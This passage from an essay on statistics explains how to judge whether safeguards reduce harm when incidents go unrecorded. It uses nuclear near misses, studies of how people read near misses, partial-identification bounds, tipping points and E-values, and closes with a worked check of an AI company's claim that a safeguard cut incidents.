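A better estimate requires separate evidence of how close each near miss came to disaster, just as Wald needed outside evidence of where enemy fire hit the planes. Engineers can sometimes supply it. If tests showed that 1 in 20 switches of the Goldsboro type fails, and there had been ten accidents in 80 years in which only such a switch prevented an explosion, the risk from such accidents would be 10/80 × 1/20, or about 0.6 percent a year. The calculation also requires a complete list of those accidents.

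### How near misses get into the record

The Pentagon's official list has 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for serious accidents with nuclear weapons, all between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser obtained another Defense Department document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967 alone. Many are trivial, but Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at one of the weapons laboratories, had never seen the document and had not heard of many of the incidents in it.

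The official list includes some less dangerous accidents and omits at least one serious one. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 accidents listed could not have led to a nuclear explosion, for instance because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material in it. The list omits an accident in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an air base in England. A fighter plane accidentally dropped its fuel tanks on the runway, and the burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosives went off. The American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened.

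Schlosser also says that ground crews at NATO bases pulled the arming wires out of atomic bombs while unloading them, which started the arming sequence, and that people rarely recorded such mistakes. The lack of official Broken Arrows since 1980 depends partly on the definition. In 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake and left them unguarded for hours, but this didn't count as a Broken Arrow. Schlosser thinks that today's weapons are much safer than the old ones, but the list of official Broken Arrows is poor evidence for that.

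As with the hospitals' error reports, a rising count of near misses can be a good sign. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that people at NASA were more likely to recognize near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. A manager who neglects safety may therefore have a shorter list of near misses than one who stresses it.

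Near misses seem most informative after a disaster, when investigators look for them. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to study near misses, but it does not show how well they predict disaster. Suppose 9 of 10 factories that exploded had earlier near misses. If 900 of 1,000 factories that never exploded also had them, a near miss would not help predict an explosion. Someone who looked only at the factories that exploded would be conditioning on the outcome and would miss this.

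### Resilience or luck

People can read Goldsboro as proof that the safeguards worked, since the bomb did not explode, or as proof that they nearly failed. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* distinguishes these two readings, calling a near miss "resilient" when people believe good preparation prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when they believe luck did. It adds that most people find near misses more reassuring than alarming.

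In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The raters judged the manager with the near miss about as favorably as the successful one, but gave the manager who failed clearly different ratings.

Participants made daily decisions in a simulation where wheels could be damaged. Two groups saw the same data on past failures, but only one also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

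Some reassurance can be reasonable if people are unsure of the odds. Suppose someone thinks the chance of damage on a trip is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, which averages 25 percent. After one trip without damage, the estimate should fall to 22 percent. If the true chance is already known, the estimate should not fall. If the wheel came back bent, the estimate should probably rise, even though the trip succeeded.

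Visible damage seems to change how people react. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about an approaching hurricane. Those who had read about an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who had not read about a near miss or had read about one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that professional risk analysts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

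Interpretations of a near miss also vary from person to person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures how readily someone interprets near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. The scores helped predict how people responded to a new near-disaster scenario. Two reviewers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a safeguard from the same event. There is less room for disagreement if they record what each part of the safeguard did, such as the three switches that failed at Goldsboro and the one that held.

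## Setting bounds and reporting the estimate

When neither an audit nor a second list can recover the events that no one noticed, an analyst can still calculate bounds on a safeguard's effect. The bounds are the range of effects compatible with the data, given few or no assumptions about the missing events.

### Worst-case bounds and how to narrow them

Suppose an organization introduces a safeguard, and reports of harm rise from 100 to 150 a year with no change in exposure. Nobody audited the reports, but people who know the organization are sure that staff reported between 20 and 60 percent of harmful events in each year. There were then between 167 and 500 events in the first year (100 / 0.60 and 100 / 0.20) and between 250 and 750 in the second. The change in harm could be anything from a halving (500 events to 250) to a 4.5-fold increase (167 to 750).

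The economist Charles Manski applied this reasoning to causal effects in 1990. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. The textbook also says that bounds on an effect often include zero, and that the method fails if the missing values have no limit. It would fail here without the 20 percent floor, because the number of unreported events would then have no upper limit.

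As with Wald's planes, more data of the same kind would not narrow the range, but knowledge about reporting can. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the reported shares in the first and second year, the earlier formula for counts gives

$$\frac{h_1}{h_0} = 1.5 \times \frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

| What the analyst assumes about the reported share | Lowest change in harm | Highest change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Between 20 and 60 percent in each year | × 0.5 | × 4.5 |
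| Also no lower in the second year | × 0.5 | × 1.5 |
| Also no more than twice as high in the second year | × 0.75 | × 1.5 |
| The same in both years | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time like this, so readers can see how much each one shrinks the range. The assumption in the second row would be reasonable if the safeguard came with an easier reporting form, but not if managers had started blaming people who reported. The last row gives a single number only because the analyst has assumed there is no selection bias.

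Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, bounded the death penalty's effect on homicide, which researchers had argued about for decades. No American state could use the death penalty in 1975. By 1977, 32 states with 70 percent of the population had laws that allowed it. Between those years, homicides per 100,000 people fell from 10.3 to 9.7 in the states with the new laws and from 8.0 to 6.9 in the others. Comparing the states with the new laws before and after suggests the laws cut the homicide rate by 0.6. Comparing the two groups in 1977 suggests the laws raised it by 2.8, and comparing the groups' changes suggests they raised it by 0.5.

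The missing data here are the homicide rates that each state would have had under the other kind of law. If those rates could have been anything from 0 to 35, slightly more than the highest rate in any state, the effect of the laws in 1977 was between −19.8 and +15.2. Assuming that the effect would have been the same in 1975 narrows this to between −9.6 and +15.2. Assuming also that there was no national trend in homicide narrows it to between −2.8 and +7.7, which still includes zero. A steep national fall in homicide for other reasons would imply that the laws increased it, and a steep rise would imply that they reduced it. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

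Bounds can also hide what an analyst knows. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) notes that two data sets can have identical bounds even if one clearly shows an effect in some group of people and the other shows none. It recommends reporting the estimate for that group as well as the bounds for everyone. If one department in the example had audited its reports and found that harm halved there, the organization should publish that result with the range of 0.5 to 4.5.

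### Trimming when a treatment changes who is observed

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but a treatment can change whose outcomes researchers see. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) developed bounds for this situation that are usually much narrower than Manski's.

Suppose a chatbot company randomly assigns 20 distressed users to a new style of reply and 20 to the old one. A week later it asks all of them to rate their distress from 0 to 10. Eight users in the old-style group answer, and their scores average 4.5. Ten in the new-style group answer, and their scores are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.4.

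Lee assumes that the treatment moves everyone in the same direction. Here that means that anyone who would answer the survey after the old replies would also answer it after the new ones. About eight of the ten would then have answered in either group, and the other two answered only because of the new replies. In general, if shares $s_1$ and $s_0$ of the treated and untreated groups answer, the extra share among the treated answers is

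$$p = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_1} = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.50} = 20\%$$

Nobody knows which two users are the extra ones, so the analyst tries both extremes. Dropping the two highest scores leaves eight that average 3, while dropping the two lowest leaves eight that average 4. If we ignore chance, the new replies reduced distress by 0.5 to 1.5 points among people who would answer either way. Worst-case bounds for all users would run from a 6.1-point reduction to a 4.9-point increase.

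Lee used the method on Job Corps, a US government training program for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. In a randomized trial, about 61 percent of applicants who could enroll had jobs four years later, compared with 57 percent of those who could not. Researchers observed wages only for people with jobs. Trimming 6.8 percent of the wages in the group that could enroll gives bounds on the wage effect from a 2 percent loss to a 10 percent gain. The worst-case bounds run from a loss of about half to a gain of more than 100 percent.

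The trimmed bounds assume that the treatment shifts everyone's chance of having a recorded outcome in the same direction. If it doesn't, the bounds can miss the true effect. In the chatbot example, the new replies might encourage some users to answer the survey and annoy others into ignoring it. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the assumption is only roughly true. The true effect is zero, but Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. The method also needs a list of everyone in each group, including those with no recorded outcome, so it can't be used with incident reports alone.

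### How different the unseen cases would have to be

Analysts who find it hard to say what range of reporting is plausible can use a tipping-point analysis, which calculates how different the unseen cases would have to be to change the conclusion. In the running example, as with the hospitals' medication errors, harm fell only if the reported share rose by more than half. People who know the reporting system can judge whether such a rise is likely. If the share was already 40 percent in the first year, it would have had to pass 60 percent, which the organization has ruled out.

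*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a treatment appears to raise the risk of a bad outcome by 13.5 percentage points, but 21 percent of outcomes are missing. The worst-case bounds run from a 7-point reduction to a 35-point increase. If people with missing outcomes had between a third and three times the risk of similar people with known outcomes, the increase is between 4 and 29 points. For the increase to disappear, their risk would have to be at least 7.1 times as high. Most untreated people in the example have a risk of 15 percent, and 7.1 times that is more than 100 percent, so the conclusion that the treatment raises risk looks safe.

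Tracing some of the missing people can make an estimate more secure than any calculation can. Martinez, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol*, followed up a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease. Nobody knew whether 384 of the 8,509 patients were alive at one year. A combination of three drugs seemed to reduce deaths by 46 percent compared with one of the two-drug combinations. That result would have lost statistical significance if patients on the three drugs had died at 6 to 7 times their earlier rate after leaving the trial. The researchers then traced 354 of the 384 through relatives, public records and a tracing company. The estimated reduction barely changed, to 49 percent, but the death rate needed to remove its statistical significance rose to more than 200 times the earlier rate.

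A high tipping point protects only against the problem that the analyst tested. Phillips, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults*, report 37 percent fewer falls among people who used the program, which is sold by the company that ran the study. If each of the 56 people who dropped out of the program had fallen 12 times, the most that anyone reported, the program would appear to nearly triple falls. The tipping point is more useful than this worst case. The benefit stops being significant if each dropout fell twice, which is 3.3 times the average for those who stayed. But participants chose their own group by answering one of two advertisements, and the tipping point does not address how people who sign up for an exercise program may differ from people who sign up to receive articles.

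A report should state how much worse the missing outcomes would have to be than predicted for the estimated benefit to lose statistical significance, and how much worse for the estimate to change sign. In a simulated registry of patients' health scores, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* finds that a treatment's benefit loses significance if treated patients who did not respond were 4.7 points worse off than predicted, and that the estimate changes sign at 7.2 points.

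### What an E-value leaves out

A related number, the E-value, is common in medical research. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were only breastfed. The E-value is 7.3, which means that smoking, which the study had not measured, could explain the whole result if it was associated with both formula feeding and these deaths by a factor of 7.3 each. If one association was weaker than that, the other would have to be stronger.

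The E-value addresses only confounding. A rise from 100 to 150 reports has a ratio of 1.5 and an E-value of 2.4, so a confounder would have to be fairly strong to explain it. But the whole rise could also occur without any confounder if staff reported 1.5 times as large a share of events. VanderWeele and Ding warn that readers must consider selection bias and missing data separately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) nonetheless suggests using both the E-value and Manski's bounds to deal with selection in AI incident databases, though only the bounds are suited to that purpose.

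Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derived a separate measure of how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with the outcome and with getting into the data for selection to explain a result. They applied one version to an old dispute about estrogen and cancer of the lining of the womb. A conventional study found an odds ratio of 12, but a study of women who had all had a diagnostic procedure found 2.3. Selection could explain the gap only if, among women not taking estrogen, cancer was more than 5.2 times as common in those who had the procedure as in those who did not. That is easy to believe, since women had the procedure because of symptoms. To use the measure, researchers must still compare risks, so they need data on people who were not harmed as well as on those who were.

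### Planning the evaluation before the safeguard

These calculations substitute for data that someone could often have collected. If a company randomly chooses which users get a safeguard and records outcomes the same way for everyone, neither confounding nor differences in reporting will bias the comparison.

Introducing a safeguard at random is much less useful for studying rare catastrophes. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations and a safeguard halves the risk, a trial needs nearly 500 million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. By then, the group without the safeguard would have had almost 50 disasters.

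Deterrence is difficult to randomize because it depends on what people believe. If users cannot tell which accounts face a penalty, the threat may deter both groups equally, and the trial will show no effect. If they can tell, they may move to accounts that don't. Suppose there are 100 attempts at misuse in each half of a service, and a penalty in one half drives 50 of them to the other. The counts are now 50 and 150, so the penalty seems to prevent two-thirds of misuse, although the total is still 200. Assigning whole countries instead of accounts would reduce this movement but leave few units to compare, and governments will not assign some deterrents, such as alliances, at random.

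An organization that wants everyone to have the safeguard eventually can still introduce it at different sites on different dates, preferably in random order. Analysts then compare sites that have it with sites that are still waiting, which removes the effect of any event that affects all sites equally. Srivastava and Sah propose studying AI laws this way, since some jurisdictions may require human oversight earlier than others. Because legislators do not pick dates at random, researchers would have to assume that early and late jurisdictions would otherwise have followed the same trend. The third death-penalty estimate above, an increase of 0.5, depends on that assumption. Manski and Pepper show that, even under this assumption, the estimate applies only to the states that adopted the laws. For the whole country, the range is −1.9 to +8.3.

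Staggered dates cannot separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of a new reporting form if each site receives both at the same time. The organization can avoid this by introducing the form everywhere several months before the rollout. A year-long rollout will probably include no examples of a catastrophe that happens once a decade. For a deterrent, sites still waiting for it may be a poor comparison, because people can change their behavior as soon as they hear that a penalty is coming.

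Another approach is to list everyone exposed at the start and find out what happened to each of them, as Martinez and colleagues tried to do. Most studies of job training do something similar by measuring total earnings, counting people without a job as earning zero. This avoids the problem of missing wages but doesn't measure the effect on wages themselves, since total earnings can rise even if wages don't. Following 10,000 people reveals little about a harm that affects one in 10 million, and if none of them suffers it, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the risk. For deterrence, nobody can list everyone a threat might have kept from acting.

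An organization can also plan an audit before it introduces the safeguard, fixing the sample size, the dates and the rules for judging each case. Suppose such an audit in the running example puts the reported share between 25 and 35 percent in the first year and between 45 and 55 percent in the second. Harm in the second year would be between 0.68 and 1.17 times its first-year level. This range is far narrower than 0.5 to 4.5, but it still does not show that harm fell. Fixing the rules in advance keeps people from choosing whichever sample or definition gives the best result. Phillips and colleagues registered their study more than six months after they had finished collecting data, so the registration offers no such protection. Random audits rarely catch very rare events, as with the unflagged conversations discussed earlier, and they cannot count attempts that a threat prevented.

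### Questions to ask of a published claim

Suppose an AI company announces that a new safeguard "cut incidents by 60%", from 500 in one quarter to 200 in the next. The table lists questions that apply to most such claims, with the answers for this one.

| Question | Answer that should lower confidence | This claim |
|---|---|---|
| How did incidents get into the count? | Only through a detector or voluntary reports | The company's detector flagged them |
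| How many occasions for harm were there? | Nobody says | Conversations fell from 10 million to 8 million |
| What is the comparison? | An unusually bad period | The quarter with 500 incidents prompted the safeguard; the four before it averaged 350 |
| Did the chance of recording an incident change? | Nobody checked, or checked only one period | The company retrained the detector at launch and has not audited it since |
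| What happened to people who left? | Nobody knows | Some may have taken their misuse to a competitor |
| How different would the unseen cases have to be to reverse the result? | Only slightly | A drop in recall from 70 to 50 percent would erase the improvement |
| When did the company choose this measure? | After seeing the results | The company does not say |
| Does the claim cover harms that are not in the data? | Yes | The company says catastrophic misuse is now less likely, but none of the incidents was catastrophic |

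Measured per conversation, the fall is 50 percent rather than 60, because incidents went from 50 to 25 per million conversations. The four earlier quarters are a fairer baseline than the bad quarter. If they had 10 million conversations each, they averaged 35 incidents per million, and the fall is 29 percent. If the detector's recall dropped from 70 to 50 percent when the company retrained it, the true rate did not fall. If recall rose from 50 to 70 percent, the true rate fell by 49 percent. Until the company audits the detector, it can say that flagged incidents per conversation are 29 percent below their earlier average, and that it does not know how much of the change came from the safeguard.
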